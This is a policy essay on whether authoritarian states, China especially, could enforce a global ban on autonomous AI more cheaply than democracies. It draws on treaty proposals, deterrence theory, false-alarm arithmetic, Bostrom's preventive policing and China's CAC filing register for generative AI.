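# Authoritarian states' enforcement advantage under a global ban on autonomous AI

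## What a global ban on autonomous AI would ask of governments at home

A global ban on autonomous AI would be a treaty under which states forbid building or running AI that acts largely on its own. No such ban is in force, but several groups that regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival have drafted agreements that come close to one. As with the treaty on chemical weapons, governments would sign, but much of the activity it covers is carried out by companies, laboratories and private citizens. Each government would therefore have to police its own population, and governments differ greatly in how readily they can do that. China already licenses AI services, controls the internet and watches its people closely. Such powers are the basis for the claim that authoritarian states (those whose rulers face no competitive elections and few independent courts or media) could enforce the ban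 more easily than democracies. Whether they could depends first on what a government would have to stop.

### Autonomous AI and tool AI

Autonomous AI pursues goals over many steps with little human direction. Tool AI, which would stay legal, does bounded tasks under human direction. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) distinguishes the two using three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (the range of tasks a system can take on) and intelligence (how well it does cognitive work). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that has all three to a high degree, and he wants governments to stop developers from building such systems.

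A self-driving car is strongly autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, works at expert level on one problem and takes no actions in the world. Aguirre classes GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, as strong only in generality. All three count as tools, although he expects that managing systems that combine two of these properties will take serious effort.

Aguirre's definition of strong autonomy would be hard to enforce because it covers both systems that carry out many-step tasks without significant human oversight and systems that people can easily make do so. A chatbot that only answers questions may thus count as autonomous because of what a user could attach to it. Aguirre grants that it may be hard to create an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily turn autonomous. Whether a model is allowed will therefore often depend on how it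 is used, which an inspector cannot determine by examining the model alone.

### What the main proposals would require

The three main texts loosely described as bans on autonomous AI limit computing power, research or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). None forbids autonomy itself, and any limits they place on it are indirect.

Aguirre comes closest, proposing four measures for governments. The first two are based on compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Developers would have to report the compute behind any model that used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) or that runs faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Hard caps would apply at 10²⁷ FLOP in total, more than any model had used when he wrote in March 2025, and at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Third, developers of systems strong in all three properties would face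 strict liability, meaning a victim need not prove fault, and executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. Fourth, licensing requirements would increase with the number of properties in which a system is strong. Training a system strong in one would need no permission, and a system strong in two would need registration. For a system strong in all three, the developer would need approval before training and, before release, a documented case that guarantees a bound on the risk, including an off-switch that nobody can remove.

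Only the compute caps in this scheme are flat prohibitions. Autonomy raises the developer's liability and the burden of proof, and a company that could really show its AGI to be safe might get a licence. (Aguirre hopes that most would give up instead.)

The domestic controls proposed in *Keep the Future Human* would place little burden on individuals. In its worked example for the United States, a federal agency keeps a register of large training runs, and chipmakers build in a check so that big clusters run only with regular permission from a remote "governor". The chapter that sets out these measures, *How to not build AGI*, argues that the caps on computing power need no "privacy-shattering surveillance" because a handful of large companies control the hardware supply. It also concedes that push-back over privacy is certain, and that as chips get faster, the rules would cover ever smaller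 clusters and eventually perhaps single processors.

The most detailed text comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would oblige each state to do the following at home:

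- Ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of already existing models above 10²³ FLOP. For other runs above 10²² FLOP, the developer must open its code and data to review, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing, on site.
- Find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip (16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025), and within 120 days bring it into a facility declared to the treaty's technical body.
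- Prohibit research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, into training spread over scattered computers, and into more efficient AI chips. The ban extends to funding, teaching and publishing such work.
- Set up or empower an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes violations. Researchers might have to sit for interviews with American and Chinese officials, and the treaty's staff might track where they work.
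- Protect whistleblowers, including those who expose their own government, and offer asylum to those from elsewhere.

The last of these duties, protecting whistleblowers, is a reason to doubt that autocracies would find every part of the treaty easier. Having police who can raid a data centre overnight does not help a state protect an engineer who reports its own secret laboratory.

The draft by Scher and colleagues hardly covers autonomy. Its definition of the methods behind frontier AI excludes anything that does not change a model's parameters, such as prompting (giving a model written instructions). A person who let a permitted model work on its own for a week would break no rule about training, provided that the work was not itself banned research. A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would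 require each party to "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence. Prevention demands more of a state than prohibition, which it can achieve by passing a law.

Under *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the advocacy group ControlAI, countries would immediately adopt laws and institutions meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, and only then build international bodies to keep the arrangement stable. Each government would need a regulator that licenses developers, limits the use of AI to improve AI, and allows a system into use only after its developer has made a valid case for its safety. The plan requires this regulator to be adequately independent of politicians, which would be hard for a one-party state to provide. Aguirre, who endorses the plan as well as his own, describes it as more centralised than his and more reliant on categorical prohibitions, with a single international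 entity doing all frontier development.

ControlAI's leaders, Leahy and Alfour, have since restated the position in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, which calls for a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence and for regulation and monitoring of its "precursors", including compute and current AI systems. The obligations would start only once a critical mass of states had joined. Leahy and Alfour touch on autonomy once, when they suggest sanctions or tariffs against countries that "automate too much of their economy". Those penalties would apply to states and don't specify anything for police to look for.

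A ban on autonomy itself would therefore go further than any of these texts. Governments would find it hardest to detect what the texts leave out, so the difference matters for the claim that authoritarian states would have an advantage in enforcing the ban.

### Where diplomacy stands

MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the draft agreement describes how the United States and China might work up to it. They would first jointly promise not to use AI for things like cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, and each would count its own chips. Next, they would set up secure channels between senior officials and give advance notice of major training runs. Negotiators would turn to verifiable limits only after that. In the conference version of their agreement, published that July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still wrote that the political will for it did not exist.

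In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced that the United States and China had agreed to a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). This corresponds roughly to the stage of opening channels on MIRI's path, which puts limits on training later and does not include a ban on autonomy.

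### What there would be to police

Large training runs are the easiest target because they need thousands of specialised chips in one place, along with the buildings and power to run them. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide from anyone, and that intelligence services can probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and write that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Their own threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, so enforcing it would depend heavily on sales records, mandatory reporting and ordinary police work.

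Research is harder to watch because it consists of people thinking and typing. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have only around 5,000 technical staff and that the top AI conferences draw about 70,000 people. Most of these people want legal, salaried careers, so a government could stop much of the research by cutting off funding and publication. But millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and a new approach to machine intelligence might need only a few researchers with ordinary computers.

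Governments would also have to deal with models that already exist. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it on suitable hardware. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download them. By Scher and colleagues' count, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many of those had open weights. They conclude that it is feasible to stop people from making large modifications to such models, but not from using them. Aguirre wants strong restrictions on what developers may release to the public. That would help with future models, but not with copies people have already downloaded, which use no electricity in storage and require no construction that a government could detect.

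Governments would find it hardest to detect someone turning an existing model into an agent, a system that takes actions on its own. This usually requires no further training of the model. The user adds scaffolding, software that passes the model's outputs to other programs (a web browser, a code editor, a second copy of the model) and feeds the results back in, so the model can move to the next step without a person's involvement.

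The hardware can be modest. Aguirre estimates that a model of GPT-4's class needs roughly 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second to match the pace at which people process text. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵, so the model would need between one and ten chips, fewer than the 16 that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Aguirre also estimates that systems that reason at length before they answer need hundreds or thousands of times more compute to keep up with a person, so a strong agent working at human speed would probably need a declared facility, though a slower one might not. An inspector who did find the 16 chips would learn little from them, because the same chips and the same weights work equally well for tool AI. Autonomy comes from the scaffolding and the instructions, and to know about those a government has to know what people are doing on their computers.

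Scher and colleagues want to restrict AI research in large part so that governments never need to monitor what people run on their own computers. They write that controls on running models, as opposed to training them, would require more invasive measures, and that monitoring consumer computers might be impossible and is "certainly not morally desirable". Historically, better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a run of about 4 × 10²² FLOP would achieve what 10²⁴ achieves now, and before long the dangerous work could be done on computers in private homes. The research ban is meant to keep enforcement at the level of data centres. Their judgement that existing models did not obviously need controls on running them dates from August 2025, and they expected monitoring to get harder the longer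 capabilities advanced before an agreement took effect.

### The argument in three steps

In discussions of such a treaty, "enforcement" can mean several things. Domestic enforcement is what a government does to make the people and companies under its jurisdiction obey the ban, such as licensing a data centre or closing an illegal one. Compliance is whether the state itself keeps the treaty, both in its own projects and in policing others. Verification is how the other parties check that it does. A government could be excellent at domestic enforcement and still cheat. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might sabotage its own chip consolidation to run a covert project, meaning a banned programme that the state secretly runs or shelters.

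With these terms in hand, the argument about authoritarian states goes as follows.

1. Autocracies have an enforcement advantage: they can suppress a given amount of banned activity at a lower financial, legal or political cost than democracies can, because they already have the licences, the filters and the informants.
2. A treaty that obliges every state to prevent the activity would legitimize those methods, and perhaps press democracies to copy them.
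3. The asymmetry would tilt both compliance and power. Democracies would fall short of their obligations or pay for meeting them in liberty and money, while autocracies would meet theirs cheaply and come out relatively stronger.

None of these steps follows automatically from the one before. Authoritarian states have only a small advantage in policing if a treaty can be enforced through chipmakers and data centres, which a democracy can regulate much as it regulates power stations. The advantage grows as the treaty extends to stored weights and home-made agents. On legitimacy, Scher and colleagues admit that centralised AI infrastructure and the tracking of researchers "could be misused for authoritarian abuse". They reply that an unchecked race would be worse, since it might leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This compares having the treaty with having none,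 so a critic could accept it and still ask which governments the treaty would favour.

The last step is the least secure, because the capacities that let a state find an illegal computing cluster in a provincial warehouse would also help it hide one of its own. A state that is very good at domestic enforcement could therefore be harder for other states to trust.

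## How detection and deterrence work, and why costs differ between states

A government enforcing a ban on autonomous AI would rely mostly on deterrence, because it could not monitor everyone who owns a capable computer. People and companies would have to conclude that breaking the ban was not worth the risk. Economists and criminologists have long studied how offenders weigh such risks, mainly for crimes like robbery and theft. Their work helps show which parts of enforcement would be easier for an authoritarian state than for a democracy, and which would be just as hard.

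### The violator's calculation

In the model that the economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, set out, a person breaks the law if the expected benefit is greater than what the same time and resources would bring in some other way. Leaving aside attitudes to risk, the threat of punishment works when

p × F > G

where p is the chance of detection and punishment, F is the penalty, and G is what the violator gains over staying legal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a small firm could make an extra $50,000 by letting an illegal agent run its back office, and that the fine is $1 million. The firm will obey if it puts its chance of detection above 5%.

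A government can raise either p or F. Raising F looks cheaper, since it takes only a new law or decree, but the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes from a review of the evidence in *Deterrence* that the certainty of apprehension deters people more than the severity of the punishment. This denies autocracies the easy advantage they would have if harsh penalties worked well, since their courts would rarely stop them from threatening decades in prison. When prosecutors in Richmond, Virginia, began to seek much longer sentences for gun crimes, the threat had no apparent effect. Young people in Florida did not offend measurably less on turning 18, when adult penalties begin. In California, people who faced 25 years or more in prison for another serious conviction had arrest rates about 20% lower than comparable people who did not, a real effect but an expensive one. By contrast, the near-certainty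 of even a short spell in jail was enough to make people pay overdue court fines.

These studies mostly concern ordinary American crime, and none tests a dictatorship's penalties. They do suggest that making a severe penalty even harsher deters little further crime. Nagin also points out that people can lose the respect of family and friends, a job and social standing just from being arrested. AI researchers in a democracy would have as much of this to lose as those in an autocracy.

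Deterrence depends on the violator's own estimate of p, so a government can also deter people by exaggerating how much it sees. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching. The bluff gives an autocracy some extra deterrence at little cost. It weakens once people have seen the system make mistakes, which they would have many chances to do under a ban lasting decades.

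### Four steps between a violation and a penalty

Nagin describes the certainty of punishment as a product of several probabilities (apprehension, prosecution after apprehension, conviction after prosecution, and so on), each with its own costs. For a ban on AI, it helps to divide up the early part of this chain. The authorities have to see the activity, recognise it as banned, identify the person responsible, and be able to act:

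p = p(see) × p(recognise) × p(identify) × p(act)

Each term assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Because the terms multiply, one weak step wastes much of the strength of the others.

A state that already monitors its internet traffic has paid for equipment that might pick up an agent as it visits websites or sends messages. A democracy would have to build such a system or require network operators to keep and hand over records. Neither would see much of a downloaded model running offline on someone's own machine. Ordinary policing helps little here, because running an illegal agent in a flat is more like fraud than robbery. After German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply, but Nagin reports that crimes like fraud, which are less affected by visible policing, changed less.

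**Recognising.** Someone has to judge what the system is doing, because inspecting its chips and weights will not show whether it is banned. An authoritarian state may already have a partial shortcut. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has since March 2022 required major platforms to file details of recommendation algorithms that could sway public opinion, and to update the filing when the system changes. A similar register would let officials treat an unlisted public service as suspect without first analysing its code. A democracy could create one by passing a law, at fairly modest cost. However, a register does not expose private users who never offer a service, and autocracies have no obvious advantage in finding them.

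China's rules for generative AI services include identity verification, so investigators can trace an account to a person. In a democracy, investigators would often have to obtain records from several companies, and legislators might have to require cloud providers to verify their customers' identities. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI strengthens authoritarian rule by helping to identify people. Once the state has a suspect, AI can confirm who that person is, which is much easier than searching a whole population for people who might be dangerous.

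Police with wide discretion can enter a building, seize computers and question the owner the same day. In a democracy, they may need a warrant first and a case that stands up in court afterwards. But an autocrat relies on many officials to carry out orders. Lian argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, an October 2026 article summarised on the Journal of Democracy's *Jie (Jason) Lian* page, that detecting a violation doesn't guarantee enforcement, because a regime's agents can shirk, defect or disobey. A local official whose city earns money from an unregistered computing cluster would have a reason not to enforce the ban.

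Another invented example shows how these steps combine. Suppose an autocracy succeeds 95% of the time at seeing, identifying and acting, while a democracy succeeds 60%, 70% and 80% of the time respectively. If each recognises only one banned agent in ten, the overall chance of punishment is about 9% in the autocracy and 3% in the democracy. The small firm facing the $1 million fine, which obeys only if the chance of punishment is at least 5%, would obey in the autocracy and cheat in the democracy. If both states could recognise nine agents in ten, the chances would rise to about 77% and 30%. The firm would then obey in both, so the autocracy's remaining advantage in policing would hardly matter.

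### Financial, legal and political cost

Becker treats enforcement as a kind of production that uses staff and equipment. A given level of enforcement costs less where police, judges, lawyers and juries are cheap, and where the technology is better (his examples include fingerprinting and wiretapping). The total cost rises with the number of offences and the share of them that the state punishes. On this account, an autocracy has no automatic financial advantage. Mass surveillance is expensive, and a small, poor dictatorship may have little of it. China's government, however, has already paid for equipment and staff to control speech and protest, so it would need to pay only the extra cost of policing AI as well.

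Democracies also have some of these tools. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers detail how AI systems can enable authoritarianism* mentions predictive policing systems in the United States and tools under development to help the immigration agency ICE find people to deport. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) reject the assumption that AI always favours autocracies in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, and write that it creates pressures and opportunities under every type of regime.

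The legal burden of enforcement consists of the laws a government has to pass, the permissions its officers have to obtain and the evidence they have to present. Regimes probably differ most in this burden, because an autocrat can often change the rules by decree and need not fear that a judge will strike them down.

Political cost is the anger that enforcement causes. Democratic governments may lose votes or face lobbying by the affected firms, while autocrats risk unrest. China's government dropped most of its zero-Covid controls in December 2022, shortly after protests against them spread across the country. The anger caused by a ban on AI would depend a good deal on how often the authorities accused the wrong people.

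### Rare violators and false alarms

Any automatic system for finding violators needs a threshold above which it flags someone as suspicious. If the state lowers the threshold, it catches more violators but also accuses more innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this tradeoff "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". They argue that it has led to cycles of tightening and sudden loosening in China, as officials target too many people and the central government then retreats.

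The dilemma is worst when violators are rare. In an example from Anastasopoulos and Lian, a 99% accurate system searches a population in which one person in 10,000 is a real threat, and nearly everyone it flags is innocent.

The same arithmetic applies to a ban on AI. In a purely illustrative example, a country has 1,000,000 people with the skills and equipment to run a banned agent, and 100 of them do. A "99% accurate" screen here flags 99% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. This case can be compared with an equally accurate screen of data centres, and with a population in which violators are one-tenth as common (the proportion in another of Anastasopoulos and Lian's examples).

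| What the state screens | Violators | Violators flagged | Innocent cases flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 people | 100 | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| 1,000,000 people | 10 | about 10 | about 10,000 | about 0.1% |
| 500 data centres | 5 | about 5 | about 5 | about 50% |

Inspectors would have to visit ten buildings to follow up the flagged data centres, whereas police would have to investigate about 10,100 people, almost all of them innocent, to find the 100 violators among a million. This would not be hugely expensive. If two officers who understood the software spent a day on each case, the work would occupy about 90 officers for a year. But they would search the homes and computers of about 10,000 innocent people, and a government that repeated the screen every month could have to do this twelve times a year. A democratic court may well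 refuse to authorise a search on a one-in-a-hundred chance of finding a violator. An autocracy could order the searches anyway, so its advantage would be largest here, although the searches would still cause resentment.

Two differences between people and data centres produce this result, and they are why an authoritarian state's advantage depends so heavily on what it has to watch. First, in the example, one data centre in 100 is breaking the rules, against one person in 10,000, so each flag is much more likely to be right. Second, there are far fewer data centres. Even if none of the 500 were cheating, inspectors would be sent to only five of them, and an unnecessary visit to an industrial building does less harm than a raid on a home.

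Nagin's evidence on street crime also supports concentrating enforcement on a few places. In Minneapolis, 3% of addresses and intersections accounted for half of all calls to the police. When police roughly doubled their patrols at these hot spots, crime calls there fell by 6% to 13%, and studies found no sign that much of the crime had moved nearby. Computing might move more readily than street crime, since an operator could split a large cluster into several small ones. Watching a few big sites would then push some activity towards sites that are harder to watch.

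Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI will not remove the calibration dilemma, for three reasons. Real threats are rare, so false alarms will outnumber them. People change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, so a model trained on last year's data is a poor guide to this year's behaviour. The data is also unreliable because local officials hide or inflate problems to please their superiors, and vendors exaggerate how well their products work.

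The claim that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rarity is too strong, because a lower error rate would change it. If the screen of a million people wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 instead of one in 100, it would produce about 100 false alarms alongside its 99 correct ones, much the same ratio as for the data centres. The case that better AI would not solve the problem therefore rests on the other two reasons, which explain why a state might never reach such a low error rate. A violator could disguise an agent as permitted software or have it work slowly. Almost any screen would also flag many honest programmers who have legal tools running all day, and a second automatic check might flag the same people again.

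There is some evidence that repression degrades the data. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes the abstract of a paper that tested AI on Chinese censorship data and found that it censored less accurately where past censorship and repression had been greater. The drop was larger during crises, and more data did not easily fix it. The proposed explanation is that frightened citizens hide what they think, which leaves the AI with little to learn from. This may apply only partly to a ban on AI. Violators would certainly hide what they were doing, but most people have no reason to disguise ordinary computer use the way they disguise political opinions.

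A state can also have people check each alert before acting on it. That reduces wrongful accusations, but Anastasopoulos and Lian note that the alerts then pile up and the system loses the speed that made it attractive.

### Bostrom's case for preventive policing

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a situation in which deterrence would not be enough. He imagines a technology that lets almost anyone cause mass destruction with materials available everywhere, as if people could make nuclear bombs from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use it even if certain to be caught. In the model above, no penalty is large enough to deter these people, so the state has to intercept them before they act. Bostrom calls the capacity to do this with extremely high reliability "preventive policing".

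His example is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI interprets the recordings as they arrive. When something looks suspicious, the system passes the feed to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone. Encryption would not protect people, since the authorities could watch what they type and what appears on their screens. If a state used the tags to enforce an AI ban, it would be much more likely to see an illegal agent and identify its user, but an officer would still have to recognise the agent as banned.

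Bostrom calculates that at around $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world continuously would cost less than 1% of world GDP. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks falling technology costs may make the $140 price possible, but he does not derive it from a budget for an actual system. He also suggests that such monitoring might save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

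False alarms would not necessarily add much to this budget. If the AI wrongly flagged one wearer in 100 every day, it would produce 80 million alerts a day. At ten minutes per alert, handling them would require about 1.7 million officers on duty daily. Even with extra staff to cover days off, the officers would cost less than a tenth of the $1.1 trillion at $30,000 each.

The numbers are much less favorable to the harsher measures that Bostrom considers. He suggests that a frightened state without a full monitoring system might imprison people in advance if unreliable indicators gave a greater than 1% probability that they would try to destroy a city. After several cities had been lost, he thinks, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. But if one person in a million is a plotter, a 99% accurate screen flags about 10,000 innocent people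 for each one, a hundred times as many as he thinks the public would accept. The screen would also miss 80 of the 8,000 plotters in a world of eight billion people, and in Bostrom's scenario each of them could destroy a city.

Whether a ban on AI needs this kind of policing depends on how much damage a single violation can do. Bostrom says that for harms that build up slowly, such as carbon emissions, the state can punish people afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. An illegal agent built on one of today's open-weight models is probably closer to this case. But if someone could train a superintelligence on a home computer, missing even one violator might be unacceptable. A ban that begins with data centres could eventually have to cover home computers as algorithms improve.

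States that already watch their citizens would have a head start. Bostrom estimates that a system like the Panopticon would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, so he considers building the capacity early and leaving most of it unused. In his scenario, a state that refused to install the necessary controls because it valued privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community", comparable to a failed state that shelters pirates. This is the strongest version of the claim that autocracies would find such a treaty easier, but Bostrom does not offer it as an overall verdict. He accepts that the same powers could protect despots from rebellion, and says he has left aside most of the arguments against them.

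He also mentions narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody needs to own a synthesis machine. The state might require tags only for people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern", or merely bar people it weakly suspects from buying dangerous equipment. If investigators could draw up such a list of 10,000 people, including 80 of the 100 violators in the earlier example, the same 99% accurate screen would flag about 79 violators and 99 innocent people. It would miss the 20 violators who were not on the list, but police would have fewer than 200 cases to investigate, few enough for a democracy to take through its courts one by one.

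## China's filing and licensing system for algorithms and generative AI

China requires companies to file many of their algorithms and AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before the public may use them. In a filing (*bei'an*), the provider submits details of its system, goes through a review and receives a number. These rules mainly cover what the public reads, hears and watches, which limits how much the filings could help officials recognise banned agents.

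### Three sets of rules

The oldest rules, in force since March 2022, cover algorithms that decide what people see online. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey of Chinese AI regulation (解, 任 and 周, 2026), these include systems that personalise feeds, rank items, filter search results or make scheduling decisions. Providers must file an algorithm and carry out a security assessment if it has "public opinion attributes" or a capacity for "social mobilisation", which broadly means that it could change what many people think or bring them together to act. The rules also protect consumers. For example, providers may not use a customer's habits to charge unfair prices, and they must let users turn off personalised recommendations.

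In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis" took effect. This is the official term for technology that generates text, speech, music, images or virtual people. The rules extend the duty to file to "technical supporters", meaning companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service, so regulators can reach developers who never deal with the public.

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in mainland China. Sabio's guide for foreign companies, *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (2026), says this includes businesses that sell access to a model through an API (an interface that lets other companies' software use it). Providers must respect "core socialist values" and keep their systems from generating content that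 the authorities prohibit, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

Because a chatbot generates text, it can fall under both the deep-synthesis rules and the Interim Measures. Its provider may need two filings, one for the algorithm and one for the generative AI service. Only services that could sway or mobilise the public have to file, but Sabio thinks this likely covers almost any generative service open to mainland users.

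Filing a generative AI service works much like applying for a licence, although filing is formally lighter because a company that files is only informing the government. Sabio warns foreign companies that their model or corporate structure may not be able to support the process at all. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that officials in Beijing offered applicants one-on-one guidance and cut the average time for a filing to two months, which is still longer than a simple notification would take.

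### How a chatbot gets its number

A Shanghai company that wants to offer the public a chatbot built on a language model it trained itself applies through the city's cyberspace office, and the CAC completes the filing at national level. According to Mondaq's legal guide *企业AI备案了吗？*, the application usually has to cover where the model came from, what data the company trained it on, what the service can do, and how the company will control content and other risks.

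The security assessment relies heavily on asking the chatbot test questions to see whether it produces prohibited content or answers requests it should refuse. Testers learn how the model behaves in conversation, but very little about what it would do if someone connected it to a web browser and left it to work for a day.

The CAC publishes each completed filing, and the company then has to display the model's name and filing number prominently in the app or on its product page. This makes some violations easy to detect, because a customer or competitor can notice that an app has no number and report it.

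A second company that builds an app on the Shanghai company's model has less to do. It registers with its local cyberspace office and explains who runs the app, which filed model it uses, what the app does and how it will meet its own safety duties. Mondaq warns that many businesses wrongly assume they can skip this step because the model's developer has already filed.

The Shanghai company may need a new filing if it changes the model substantially. Mondaq lists heavy fine-tuning (further training on new data) and structural alterations as possible reasons, but the public rules set no exact threshold for either. Writing new prompts, connecting the model to a store of documents or arranging its work into a sequence of steps usually doesn't require a new filing. Officials enforcing a ban on autonomy would need nearly the reverse, since prompts and scaffolding are usually what make a model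 an agent.

Applied to common cases, Mondaq's account of the rules gives these results:

| What someone in China does | What the current rules require |
|---|---|
| Trains a model and offers it to the public as a chatbot | National filing |
| Builds a public app on another company's filed model | Registration with the local office |
| Runs an unfiled open-weight model as a public service | Usually a national filing |
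| Retrains a filed model heavily and offers the result to the public | Probably a new national filing |
| Adds new prompts or a new workflow to a filed model | Usually no new filing for the model |
| Runs an agent for its own employees only | Usually neither filing nor registration |
| Develops a model in a laboratory without offering it to the public | Neither |
| Runs a downloaded model at home for private use | Neither |

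The last three cases matter most for a covert or home-made agent. A company that offered no generative service to the public could have software agents run its entire back office and never appear on the register.

The register also appears to track changes to models only loosely. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) records a change to just one existing filing in September and October 2026. The register listed more than 1,100 services at the start of that period. Developers surely updated far more than one of them in two months, so most updates probably do not lead to a published change.

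### How the register has grown

The CAC's notice gives totals of 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications up to 31 October 2026. Sources for earlier totals include CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*.

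| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 346 | – | CGTN |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 | Digital Policy Alert |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 | Mondaq |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 | Sabio |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | ABC Color |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

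The CAC completed 446 filings in 2025 and 497 in the first ten months of 2026. Registrations are increasing faster, by 31% in September and October. A growing share of the register therefore consists of applications that local offices handle and that use models the CAC has already reviewed.

As ABC Color points out, these are counts of services and applications, not of models or companies. They are still small compared with the number of people using generative AI in China, which had passed 700 million by the end of June 2026. On average, there was one entry on the register for every 440,000 users. A government can feasibly deal with about 2,200 services individually, and the number is that low because the register lists providers, not users.

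### Penalties for unfiled services

The CAC enforces the rules largely through campaigns. In one that began in April 2025, it had dealt with more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products by late June, according to The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). It began another in April 2026, this time making failure to file or register one of the main targets of the first phase. Mondaq reports that officials in that phase acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content, dealt with some 26,000 accounts and took more than 1,300 AI goods off sale.

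The 14,000 products are roughly nine times the number of entries on the register at the end of June. The campaign also covered other offences, and the total does not separate them, so it can't show what share of services lacked a filing. Sources also disagree about whether the figure is national. Sing Tao Headline's *AI拟人化管理办法7.15实施 豆包及通义千问同日下线智能体功能* (2026) credits Shanghai alone with removing more than 14,000 agents, while Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, attributes the figure to the national campaign. Either way, many providers had broken some rule, even though the Interim Measures had been in force for nearly three years and the state has extensive control over its internet.

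Few details about punishment have been published. Mondaq describes an unnamed company that used a filed model's API to add an AI question-and-answer function to its product. The company thought it had nothing further to do, but local officials made it complete the missing procedure and correct the product. Mondaq doesn't mention a fine.

That outcome was mild, but a company that wants Chinese customers has a lot to lose if officials take its product offline. The threat works because the violator gains by serving the public, and the state can take that gain away. It would have much less effect on someone who uses an illegal agent privately to trade shares or write software, because that person has no public product to lose and officials could not identify them by a missing filing number.

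In July 2026 the government proposed stronger measures in a draft revision of its general rules on internet services, which date from 2000. The draft, published in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026), would require anyone offering an internet information service to have approval from the telecoms authority. Companies that connect services to the internet would have to check the approval number and turn away anyone without one. If the government adopts the draft, it will have to watch fewer businesses itself, because these companies will do part of the checking.

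The draft would also create a blacklist of serious offenders, who could face restrictions or a ban on running internet services. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues in CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) that this would help against offenders who keep starting again under new companies. Someone selling illegal agents could do the same, so a blacklist of people and firms could be more useful under an AI ban than a larger fine.

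### What the register leaves out

The register's gaps follow from its purpose, which is to prevent AI from spreading political content the Communist Party dislikes. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) describes how political requirements have increasingly become part of the design and operation of AI systems. Exempting private use and research fits the Party's aim, because a model that criticises the Party inside a laboratory does little political harm. But a dangerous autonomous system could do great harm from the same laboratory before anyone offered it to the public.

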